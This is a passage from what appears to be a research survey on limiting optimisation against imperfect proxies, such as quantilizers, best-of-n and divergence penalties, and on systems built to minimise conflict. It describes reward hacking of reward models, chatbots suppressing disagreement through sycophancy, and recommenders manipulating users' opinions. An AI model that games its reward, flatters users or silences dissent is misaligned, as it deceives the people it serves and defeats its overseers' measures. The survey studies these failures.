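Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the base policy takes each with probability 0.001, so the probability of disaster is one in a billion. A quantilizer that makes each decision separately with q = 0.01 could raise the probability of each action to 0.1, and the probability of disaster to one in 1,000. If it chose the whole sequence at once with the same q, it could raise the probability of disaster only to one in ten million.

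### Best-of-n and the safety of the base policy

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It never makes a response more than n times as likely, so expected harm is at most n times that of the base policy. With n = 100 and a base policy that gives a harmful response one time in 1,000, the limit is again 0.1. The exact worst case is slightly lower, about 0.095 (1 − 0.999^100), because best-of-n cannot return a harmful response unless it draws at least one.

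Under the same limit, the quantilizer achieves a slightly higher average proxy score than best-of-n. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns responses that score on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100.

Both guarantees limit harm to a multiple of the base policy's harm, so the protection they give depends on how safe the base policy is. A developer who checks 3,000 responses and finds no harm can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. That may be enough if the harm is a rude answer. But to guarantee that a more serious harm occurs no more than once in a million responses after selection with q = 0.01, the base rate must be below one in 100 million. Establishing this in the same way would take about 300 million harmless responses, and the people or models checking them would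 have to be able to recognise the harm.

### What KL divergence penalties do

In reinforcement learning, developers usually penalise KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues tested this penalty with a policy and a proxy that each had 1.2 billion parameters. With a stronger penalty, training settled at a lower KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same as without a penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. However, it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold reward. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments.

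They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, already discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version, which indirectly slows the growth of KL divergence from the base policy. This indirect effect seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

A penalty that works like early stopping can still be useful, because a developer who sets it well can keep optimisation below the point where it starts to do harm. But setting it well requires knowing roughly where that point is. The penalty also doesn't always protect against rare responses that the proxy vastly overrates, because when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit them with almost no increase in KL divergence.

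### Penalties based on chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence, written χ², is another measure of how far the optimised policy π has moved from the base policy π₀:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × [π(y) / π₀(y)] − 1

KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become, while chi-squared divergence averages the factor itself. The two differ most for rare responses. In the earlier example, raising the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a hundred produces less KL divergence than best-of-4, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100, compared with 1.3 for best-of-4.

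In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use this measure to prove a lower limit on true value. Let r be the correlation between proxy score and true value under the base policy, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations under that policy. If r is positive and the optimised policy never does anything that the base policy could not do, then

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

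The proof expresses proxy score and true value in standard deviations from their averages, then subtracts r times the true value from the proxy score. The remainder is the part of the proxy score that true value does not explain, and it has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from one policy to another can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The unexplained part of the gain in proxy score is therefore at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and the rest must come from true value.

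A developer can maximise the right-hand side of the inequality instead of the proxy score alone. This is the average proxy score minus a penalty. The penalty is √χ² multiplied by the proxy's standard deviation and by √(1 − r²), so it is smaller for better proxies.

For Gans's original proxy, where r is 0.88, this produces a policy that returns A about 95% of the time, C about 5% and B never. The inequality guarantees a true value of at least 0.834, and the actual value is 0.875. The best setting of the KL divergence penalty gave 0.862, but we had to know the true value of every output to find that setting. The weight here depends only on the proxy's standard deviation and its correlation with true value on ordinary outputs.

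That correlation may be harder to estimate than it looks. The theorem turns a question about extreme outputs into one about ordinary outputs, but rare outputs can still determine the answer. In the earlier variant where C appears only once in a million outputs, the correlation is about 0.999993, and the correct penalty keeps C below one response in 10,000. But a sample of 10,000 outputs would probably contain only A and B. The estimated correlation would then be exactly 1, so the penalty would disappear and full optimisation would make the system return C every time.

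The guarantee also doesn't cover every real improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases where some policy would improve both the proxy score and true value, but the right-hand side can never rise above zero. In those cases, a developer who insisted on a guarantee would have to stay with the base policy.

### Penalising states as well as actions

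For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences from the base policy in how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, not just in which action it chooses in a given situation. Small changes in behaviour can add up. A policy that gives a patient slightly less insulin at every step acts much like the base policy, but the patient's glucose level may end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on the choice of action can guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that writes a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

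They tested both kinds in five environments, three of them adapted from the work of Pan and colleagues. In the insulin task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. The next table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
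|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering (grid world) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every proxy did net harm. Either penalty prevented most or all of that harm, but only the chi-squared penalty clearly improved on the base policy in the insulin task. Most of that improvement came from including states in the penalty, since a KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone gave the best result (−10.24). In the chatbot task, the two penalties' results differ by less than the KL penalty's results vary between runs. The advantage of chi-squared divergence is therefore clearer in theory than in practice.

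The table also overstates how well every penalty would work in practice, because it shows results for the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward. A developer could not identify that weight without measuring true reward. For the chatbot, true reward was the score of a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on that score for comparison, because they found that it could also be exploited under enough optimisation pressure.

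### Choosing among samples without a turning point in n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use chi-squared divergence to improve on best-of-n. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, and that the developer has a reward model whose root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses is ε. They compare each method with a good policy that the developer would like to match. Coverage, C, is how many times likelier that policy's responses are than under the base policy, on average. (It equals the chi-squared divergence plus 1.) Leaving out constant factors, best-of-n falls short of the good policy by at most

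maximum reward × C × log(maximum reward / ε) / n + ε√n

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a good response is more likely to turn up, but the second grows because more responses that the reward model overrates turn up too. With a maximum reward of 1, a coverage of 10 and an error of 0.01, the sum is smallest at about 440 draws. At 10,000 draws it exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues also prove that the growing term reflects real failures in some cases, and that a developer may be unable to tell where the decline begins, especially since that point can differ between prompts.

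The difficulty is that n does two jobs. It determines how many responses the system searches and how strongly it selects for the proxy score. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It draws n responses and gives each a weight of

max(0, (proxy score − λ) / β)

where β controls how cautious the method is and λ is set so that the weights average 1. It then samples a response with probability proportional to its weight. Responses that score below λ have no chance of selection. Above λ, the weight rises in proportion to the score, whereas under a KL divergence penalty it rises exponentially.

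These weights give the best possible policy under a chi-squared penalty. Once n is large enough, further draws may still lower true value, but not below a fixed limit that depends on β. With the right β, the shortfall is at most a constant times ε√C, which matches the best guarantee any method can give from this information. A KL divergence penalty can fail to meet this bound whatever its weight, and simulating it by sampling can take far more responses. With a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the number needed is on the order of e^10, or about 22,000, compared with about 10 for the chi-squared penalty, ignoring logarithmic factors.

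Huang and colleagues tested their method on school mathematics questions with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four reward models. With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while their method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. Improving the proxy therefore helped more than improving the selection method. The comparison favours their method, because they used the best β for each case but kept n fixed for best-of-n. Many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant.

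The right β depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, and a developer may know neither. A mistake in β weakens the method's guarantee, but the weaker guarantee still holds when someone later draws more samples.

### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can try to make the proxy harder to exploit instead of limiting the optimisation pressure. One way is to train several reward models, for example from different random starting points, and combine their scores. The combined score may be the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three models score one response 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, and another response 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5, the second has the higher average but the first has the higher minimum. Taking the minimum protects against responses that only some of the models overrate.

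Using several proxy models helps less when they make the same mistakes. If true value and each model's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, true value rises half as fast as a single model's score. Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, so true value rises 80% as fast as the average score. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, this falls to about 62%, and even infinitely many models would raise it only to 67%. Shared mistakes also matter when errors are rare and large. If each of three models overrates one response in 1,000, all three overrate the same response once in a billion if their errors are independent, but once in 1,000 if they share them.

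Reward models trained on the same judgements are likely to share some errors, so combining them in an ensemble is unlikely to correct them all. Experiments fit this expectation. Coste and others report that ensembles help to reduce over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and others conclude in the title of their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble can therefore delay the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, but does not remove it.

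### Retraining on fresh judgements

Another way to move the turning point is to collect new judgements as the policy changes. The developer optimises for a while, asks people to compare the new policy's responses, trains a new reward model on their choices and continues. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. If the developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

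R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward but does not affect the part of the shortfall that α captures, such as regressional failure.

The formula has striking consequences. The turning point in d moves out by a factor of k, so the KL divergence at the turning point rises by a factor of k², and the highest gain rises by a factor of k. With α = 1 and β = 0.4:

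| Rounds (k) | KL divergence at turning point (nats) | Gain at turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 80 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 321 | 7.2 |

These figures depend on the coefficients α and β staying the same in every round, although later policies may write responses that are harder to judge. They also depend on the distances adding up, so that k rounds of d/k take the policy a distance d from the base policy. Gao and colleagues based this second assumption on how KL divergence grew during their training runs, and left tests of repeated retraining to future work.

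They also say that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. In this example, if gold rewards are normally distributed, even a perfect proxy can gain at most √(2 × 20), or about 6.3, standard deviations at 20 nats. The formula predicts more than that from 13 rounds onwards, so it must have broken down by then. It is best read as a reason to expect a large benefit from the first few rounds. Even then, retraining cannot remove an error that the judges keep making.

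### Finding the turning point

An obvious objection to all advice about mild optimisation is that a developer cannot see the turning point without a measure of the true goal. Experiments tend to hide this problem. Aouad and colleagues, for example, used the gold reward to choose the best number of draws for each proxy, so a developer without that reward could at best match their peak gains.

A measure that is too expensive to use in training may still be affordable for occasional checks. For example, with about 1,600 human ratings of each of two saved versions of a model, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in true value at the usual 5% significance level. That is far fewer ratings than the tens of thousands of comparisons that may go into a reward model. The checks would miss harms that the raters cannot recognise, and would probably miss a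 fall caused by one disastrous response in a million.

The developer also doesn't need to find the peak exactly if the curve is as flat there as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n implies, because stopping well short of the estimated peak then makes the result only slightly worse. If the curve drops suddenly, the estimate itself is unreliable, so a rule like Karwowski and colleagues' uses a known limit on the proxy's error instead.

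Aouad and colleagues advise raising KL divergence by as much as the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons rises. This could help a developer who has already measured the turning point for one reward model estimate it for another trained on more data. If careful human evaluation showed a turning point at 6 nats for a model trained on 30,000 comparisons, the rule would suggest about 8.3 nats for a similar one trained on 300,000. However, their experiments did not test this rule.

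### Hard tasks and competition

Even if a developer knows how much optimisation is safe, that amount may be too little to solve hard problems. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a quantilizer built on a model of what a good human would do. If it draws a single sample, it is very unlikely to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are rare under the base policy.

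The bound on harm also applies to success, which makes this trade-off precise. If the base policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000. A one-in-ten chance of success would require q = 0.00001 or less. If the base policy does harm in one response out of 1,000, the limit on the probability of harm would then be at least 100, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

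A developer can improve the base policy instead of selecting harder. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting the model to write as an extremely capable person. If a better base policy solved the problem once in 20 attempts, q = 0.5 could give a one-in-ten chance of success, and harm could at most double. But much of a modern model's ability may come from earlier optimisation against other proxies, so the developer would have to measure the new base policy's harm before relying on the bound. The method suits tasks where success is much more common than serious harm, and offers little where both are equally rare.

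*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company could reserve expensive safety measures for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry a risk of catastrophe. This is a response to the standard objection that a company that pays for such measures will lose business to one that doesn't. If a safer system cost 20 times as much and handled 1% of the work, total costs would rise by 19%. At 0.1% of the work, they would rise by about 2%.

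This works only if the company can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous. If it uses an automatic classifier, the classifier's score becomes another proxy, and a task that looks harmless may be one that the safer system should have handled. The reply is more convincing for tasks with an obvious risk, such as controlling a power grid, than for a long series of ordinary decisions that are harmful only in combination.

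The objection is also stronger in some cases than in others. Stopping best-of-n early saves computing power, and a company that optimises past the turning point pays more for a worse product. This strengthens Grace's economic case for restraint, but that case still depends on buyers noticing the damage. If buyers judge products by a benchmark score or by how convincing an answer sounds, a company that stops at the turning point may look worse than its rivals. Companies would then still have an incentive to go past that point, even with better methods for finding it.

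## What an AI system told to minimise conflict would optimise

A company that builds an AI system to reduce conflict must decide how hard to push it, but first it must choose what to measure. Conflict has no natural unit, and several quantities could stand in for it:

| Quantity | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Hostile messages | Polite contempt, fear-mongering, and whether the anger is justified |
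| Complaints | Problems that people do not report because they see no point or fear the consequences |
| Stated disagreement | Objections that people keep to themselves |
| Distance between opinions | Why opinions moved, and how people treat those who disagree with them |
| Dislike of the other side | What the dispute is about, and who has a fair grievance |

### How each measure can mislead

Hostile messages are probably the easiest to count, because platforms already use automatic classifiers to detect abuse. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* points out that much violence comes from fear rather than hatred. A rumour that a minority threatens local children can lead to violence without breaking any rule against hate speech. A count broad enough to include such rumours would also catch useful messages like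 crime reports, which can harden attitudes but which people need to stay safe.

Some researchers try to separate hostility from criticism. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) bases the distinction partly on whether the writer accepts the opponent's legitimacy. Its "criticism" category covers disagreement that sticks to the issue and doesn't disparage anyone. The paper acknowledges that this is only one form of legitimate dispute, since people can argue passionately and still accept each other's right to take part.

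Other measures target argument itself. *Into the Battlefield* (2019) scores pairs of texts for conflict, focusing on argumentative rather than aggressive conflict. The score could help someone study online debate, but a system that minimised it would reduce argument and might not reduce abuse.

Complaints may fall because a company has fixed a problem or because it has hidden the complaint form. The count also depends on who dares to complain. Tenants who fear eviction and employees who fear dismissal probably stop complaining sooner than customers with nothing to lose, so the first complaints to disappear may be among the most important.

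Stated disagreement has a similar weakness, because a chatbot can eliminate it by agreeing with everything a user says. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), projects that involve the public in design often push towards harmony and consensus, which can unintentionally silence important disagreements. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a chatbot should keep conflicts of values visible and be able to hold its view under pressure. If it changes its view, the user should be able to tell whether it had a reason or was only appeasing them.

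*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) trained a recommender to depolarise simulated users. Their beliefs shifted dramatically and ended up much closer together, mostly in two groups slightly to the left and right of centre. The distance between their opinions would be equally small if they had changed their minds after weighing good evidence, so measuring that distance can't distinguish learning from manipulation.

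Stray (2021), in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, recommends monitoring a different kind of measure, such as the "feeling thermometer", a survey question about how warmly people feel towards a group. Political scientists call dislike and distrust between groups affective polarisation, as distinct from disagreement about issues. A measure of dislike is closer to the harm because it doesn't penalise disagreement. But people may have good reason to dislike a group that wants to take away their rights, and their ratings might also improve only because they stopped hearing about the dispute.

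### Why some conflict is worth keeping

Stray draws on conflict transformation, a peacebuilding tradition that tries to make conflict more constructive, and he does not aim to minimise conflict. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, he says the tradition treats conflict as a normal part of how societies change, and gives the example of democracy, where people vote instead of hitting each other. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that justice sometimes requires conflict and that people need it to hold the powerful to account. It calls the suppression of all conflict "authoritarian pacification".

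The political theorist Chantal Mouffe distinguishes antagonism, in which opponents treat each other as illegitimate enemies, from agonism, in which they fight to win but accept each other's right to do the same. She thinks democracy should turn antagonism into agonism. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) summarises her position as the view that consensus without exclusion is impossible. If she is right, a conflict score close to zero is a reason to ask whose views are missing.

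The main rival view, deliberative democracy, holds that fair and open debate can lead to rational agreement. Mouffe attributes it mainly to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* explains the contrast but also reports an objection that Mouffe reads Habermas too narrowly and that his theory leaves more room for contestation than she allows.

This dispute matters less than it might seem for a system that minimises conflict, because silencing objectors would fail by either side's standard. Deliberative theorists, too, regard an agreement as legitimate only if everyone could speak freely and nobody excluded relevant information.

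Still, disagreement is not always valuable. The psychologist Morton Deutsch, cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, noted that two parties may want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it, or may misunderstand each other's position. A mediator who clears up a misunderstanding removes a disagreement, usually without losing anything valuable.

### The case for reducing conflict

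Deutsch also observed that destructive conflict tends to spread and to continue after people have forgotten what started it. Each side relies more on threats and deception, and puts more pressure on its own members to agree. By the time violence begins, attitudes may have hardened so much that the violence is difficult to stop. This is a reason to intervene early, when the conflict is still mostly dislike and distrust.

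Hostility also suppresses dissent. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that people who might calm an online discussion, especially women, may find it too toxic to join. Stray believes that political hostility has made Americans of all views afraid to say what they think. If so, a system that removed harassment could at first reduce conflict and increase valued dissent.

Hendrix put a common objection to Stray, that worrying about polarisation is misplaced when some people are suffering injustice and democracy is under threat. Stray largely accepted that description but said that a society needs peace as well as justice. He argues for a "just peace", which deals with the injustices behind a conflict, because otherwise the fighting will start again. None of the five measures above includes those injustices, so a system could score very well with a peace that leaves them in place.

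The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concludes that platforms should encourage constructive conflict over destructive conflict, without trying to eliminate conflict or decide which side is right. It argues that an imperfect measure of conflict is helpful as long as platforms do not optimise strongly for it, and cites Manheim and Garrabrant, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in support. Its position on conflict is an instance of the view that proxies work under mild optimisation.

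Tech Policy Press's *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* criticises a proposal to reward posts that bridge political divides, arguing that algorithms undermine mutual understanding at every level. But a platform that ranks posts has to use some measure. If it ignores conflict, it may keep rewarding the posts that attract the most comments and shares, which are often divisive.

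### A score that cannot fall below zero

The number of hostile messages or complaints cannot be negative, so a system that starts with 20 complaints can improve its score by at most 20. This limit rules out the unlimited scores in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

A limit on the score does not make the proxy safe, however, as the earlier example of the judge with bounded errors showed. Several very different situations have the best possible conflict score, which is zero. Colleagues may make no complaints because they have settled their disputes, because they have stopped speaking to each other, or because they expect punishment for speaking up. While reducing the score to zero, the system can also use up goods that the score omits, as in the theorem on omitted attributes.

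Measuring the rate of hostile messages instead of the count helps a little. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 messages a day, of which 50 are hostile. If a moderation system removes half of all messages at random, the number of hostile messages halves but their share stays at 5%. If it removes 40 hostile messages and 400 others, the share falls to 1.8%, whereas removing only the 40 hostile ones would reduce it to 1.0%. The rate therefore gives the system some incentive to keep ordinary messages. But the share would also be 1.0% if the 400 others were criticisms and the system encouraged 400 cheerful messages to replace them.

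### Two people with opposite opinions

Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 mathematical model of opinion change shows how disagreement can disappear while everyone still thinks what they thought before. Each person in the model has an inner opinion that never changes and an expressed opinion that responds to other people. *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as one of the few of its kind that researchers have validated, though only on small and medium-sized groups.

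Suppose two people have inner opinions of 1 and −1, and a tie of strength w connects them. Each repeatedly sets their expressed opinion to a weighted average of their own inner opinion, with weight 1, and the other's expressed opinion, with weight w. The two are mirror images, so their expressed opinions settle at z and −z, where

z = (1 − wz) / (1 + w)

which gives

z = 1 / (1 + 2w)

Disagreement is the strength of the tie multiplied by the squared difference between the expressed opinions:

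disagreement = w × (2z)² = 4w / (1 + 2w)²

In the next table, the last two columns add up the squares for both people.

| Tie strength w | Expressed opinions | Disagreement | Squared expressed opinions | Squared gaps between inner and expressed opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | ±0.83 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | ±0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | ±0.20 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
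| 10 | ±0.05 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 1.81 |

Disagreement is zero when the two people have no contact, peaks at w = 0.5, and approaches zero again when the tie is so strong that both say almost the same thing. A system that adjusted w in small steps to reduce disagreement would separate them if w started below 0.5 and push them towards saying the same thing if it started above. Their inner opinions would remain 1 and −1 in both cases.

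The quantities in the table obey a simple identity:

squared gap between inner and expressed opinion + 2 × disagreement + squared expressed opinion = squared inner opinion

where disagreement is a sum over pairs of people and the other terms are sums over individuals. In this example the total is always 2. The identity holds for any number of people. Once opinions have settled, the gap between a person's inner and expressed opinion equals the sum, over everyone they know, of tie strength times the difference between their expressed opinions. Multiplying each person's gap by their expressed opinion and adding up the results gives exactly the total disagreement. If we then write each inner opinion as the expressed opinion plus the gap, and square it, we get the identity.

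If the system cannot change inner opinions, it can only move conflict from one term to another. Raising w from 0.5 to 10 cuts disagreement from 0.50 to 0.09, but the squared gaps grow from 0.50 to 1.81.

Those gaps could represent hidden dissent or sincere compromise, because the model uses the same averaging rule for both. *Towards Consensus* (2022) mentions a result that fits the first reading. Expressed opinions are the equilibrium of a game in which each person minimises a penalty for departing from their inner opinion and for differing from the people they know. At equilibrium, nobody can lower their own penalty by saying something else. The model also assumes that inner opinions are fixed, so it cannot be used to estimate how often real people are persuaded.

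### What researchers have minimised in this model

Researchers who use the model apply the word "conflict" to several different quantities. Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, use it for disagreement plus polarisation, where polarisation is the sum of squared distances between expressed opinions and their average. *A Nearly-Linear Time Algorithm for Minimizing Risk of Conflict in Social Networks* (2023) uses it for either the sum of squared expressed opinions or a measure called resistance, which is the sum of the products of each person's inner and expressed opinions. *Fast Evaluation for Relevant Quantities of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) reports that earlier work called disagreement "external conflict", and it calls the squared gaps between inner and expressed opinions "internal conflict". The sum of these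 two is called stress.

For the two people in the example, the choice between these quantities determines what a system would do:

| Quantity to minimise | Value with two people | Where it is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 4w/(1 + 2w)² | No contact, or an extremely strong tie |
| Polarisation | 2/(1 + 2w)² | An extremely strong tie |
| Disagreement plus polarisation (here equal to resistance) | 2/(1 + 2w) | An extremely strong tie |
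| Stress | 4w/(1 + 2w) | No contact |

Two developers could both claim to be minimising conflict, and one would isolate these people while the other pushed them to conform.

Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017) began the study of networks that minimise disagreement and polarisation together in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*. Their example has three people, two with an inner opinion of 0 and one with an inner opinion of 1. A system can add one tie of strength 1. If it connects the two who agree, disagreement is 0 and polarisation is 0.667. If it connects two who disagree, disagreement is 0.111 but polarisation falls to 0.222. A system that minimises only disagreement would add the first tie. For the same reason, *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019) predicts that polarisation will rise when an outside actor adjusts a network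 to minimise disagreement alone.

Minimising the sum avoids this problem but encourages conformity. Wang and Kleinberg prove that adding a tie never increases disagreement plus polarisation. If everyone's inner opinions are fixed, the sum falls most when the tie joins two people who express very different opinions but are already close in the network. Wang and Kleinberg also prove a version of the identity above, which *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* calls a "conservation law" and credits to earlier work. The identity implies that whenever a change to the network lowers disagreement plus polarisation, stress rises by the same amount. Wang and Kleinberg, who call stress "unhappiness", describe this as a paradox and leave it for future research.

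Musco and colleagues applied their method to a network of Reddit users who discussed politics. They found that, in the model, rearranging the ties could reduce disagreement plus polarisation about 60,000-fold without changing anyone's inner opinion. If we measure opinions from their average, the identity implies that the gaps between inner and expressed opinions make up more than 99.99% of the total. Everyone would express almost the same opinion, whatever they thought. This is a prediction of the model, and Musco and colleagues did not test it on the users.

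They also studied a system that changes people's inner opinions, for example through targeted advertising. This reduces the total instead of moving it between the terms, but whether that is an improvement depends on how the system persuades people, which the model does not include.

### Where the turning point falls

The opinion model does not separate harmful conflict from valued dissent, so it cannot show when reducing conflict starts to do more harm than good. The next example separates them, using numbers invented for illustration.

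A community starts with 10 units of harmful conflict, such as threats and harassment, and 10 units of valued dissent. The proxy counts both, so the score starts at 20. If a system removes h units of harmful conflict and d units of dissent, true value changes by

h − d²/4

The first unit of lost dissent costs only 0.25, because other people can still raise similar objections. The tenth costs 4.75.

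The system must reduce total conflict by R = h + d, where h is the harmful conflict it removes and d is the dissent it removes. R serves as the optimisation pressure. The system removes the easiest cases first, so the effort required grows quadratically. If dissent takes four times as much effort to remove as harmful conflict, the total effort is h² + 4d². The system minimises this total by keeping h = 4d, where one more unit of either kind takes the same effort to remove. It therefore removes four units of harmful conflict for every unit of dissent until the harmful conflict runs out at R = 12.5. After that, it can only remove dissent.

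If dissent is four times as cheap, the ratio is reversed, and the system removes four units of dissent for every unit of harmful conflict. If the costs are equal, it removes equal amounts. The change in true value is then:

| Total reduction R | Dissent four times as costly | Equal costs | Dissent four times as cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
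| 4 | 3.04 | 1.00 | −1.76 |
| 8 | 5.76 | 0.00 | −8.64 |
| 12.5 | 8.44 | −3.52 | −22.50 |
| 16 | 1.00 | −8.00 | −19.00 |
| 20 | −15.00 | −15.00 | −15.00 |

When dissent is hard to remove, true value rises until R = 12.5, where it peaks at about 8.4, and net harm begins at about R = 16.3. The turn is abrupt, from a gain of about 0.55 in true value per extra unit of reduction just before the peak to a loss of 1.25 per unit just after it. A company that checked true value regularly up to R = 12 would see steady gains and might reasonably decide to continue. Karwowski and colleagues' optimiser could turn just as suddenly when it met a boundary. Here the boundary is the point where no harmful conflict remains.

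When dissent is easy to remove, true value peaks at about R = 0.6, with a gain of only 0.06. Net harm begins at R = 1.25, when the system has removed about 6% of all conflict. True value is again lowest at R = 12.5, where the system has removed all the dissent but most of the harmful conflict remains. It then recovers slightly, because only harmful conflict is left to remove.

Even that small early gain depends on the assumption that the first losses of dissent hardly matter. If every unit of dissent were worth half as much as removing a unit of harmful conflict, true value would fall from the first step when dissent is easy to remove, but would still rise until R = 12.5 when dissent is hard to remove.

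All three systems have the same objective and produce the same silence at R = 20. Before that, the objective can fail late or almost immediately, depending on which kind of conflict is easier to remove.

Which kind of conflict is easier to reduce probably varies by setting. People who profit from hostility have a reason to evade moderation, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that conflict tends to move elsewhere when a platform removes those involved. A mild critic, by contrast, may give up after one warning. But if a platform's ranking formula encourages hostility, the platform can easily remove much of it by changing the formula. And people with a serious grievance may keep raising it even when they suffer greatly for doing so.

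The example also treats the effort needed to remove harassment and the effort needed to remove dissent as fixed and separate. If harassment keeps critics away, removing it could bring some of them back and delay the turning point. If people see how one critic is treated and learn that it is safer to say nothing, dissent becomes easier to remove over time, and the turning point would come earlier.

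## Evidence on dissent in systems that reduce conflict

Several studies record what happened to minority views in systems that optimise for agreement, politeness or user approval. Most of these studies test only one or two levels of optimisation pressure.

### Writing statements that a group will accept

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that drafts a joint statement for people who disagree. Small groups in the UK wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to tax unhealthy food. A 70-billion-parameter model generated 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A reward model then predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, and the system chose the one with the highest average. This is best-of-16, with predicted agreement as the proxy.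 Training and testing involved 3,211 people.

The researchers also had the same model write a single statement with no selection, which gives two levels of optimisation pressure to compare. People agreed slightly more with the selected statements. The lowest rating in each group was also higher for these statements, although the system maximised only the average. At this level of pressure, the strongest dissenters seem to have benefited from selection.

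But people can agree with a statement that leaves out their objection. In a randomly chosen example from the paper, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits, to reduce pollution and deaths. Another wanted them only in places such as built-up areas, and the third was mostly content with the current limits. The system wrote that the current limits were appropriate, and that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of driving fast. Its statement left out both requests for lower limits. One example can't show how common such omissions are, or that selection caused this one, because an unselected statement might have left out the same requests.

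In another test, Bakker and colleagues withheld some people's opinions from the model without telling those people. On a seven-point scale, these people agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less than the people whose opinions the model had read, but they rated the quality of the writing about the same. The system therefore depends on people telling it what they think, and it may serve people less well if they keep their objections to themselves. Bakker and colleagues also warn that someone could misrepresent the minority by presenting a consensus statement as unanimous.

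### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) developed this system into the "Habermas Machine". The machine predicts how each participant would rank the candidate statements and combines the predicted rankings as in an election, weighting everyone equally. Participants then criticise the winning statement in private, and the machine writes new candidates that take their criticisms into account. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay by members of the same team, gives 32 as a typical number of candidates.

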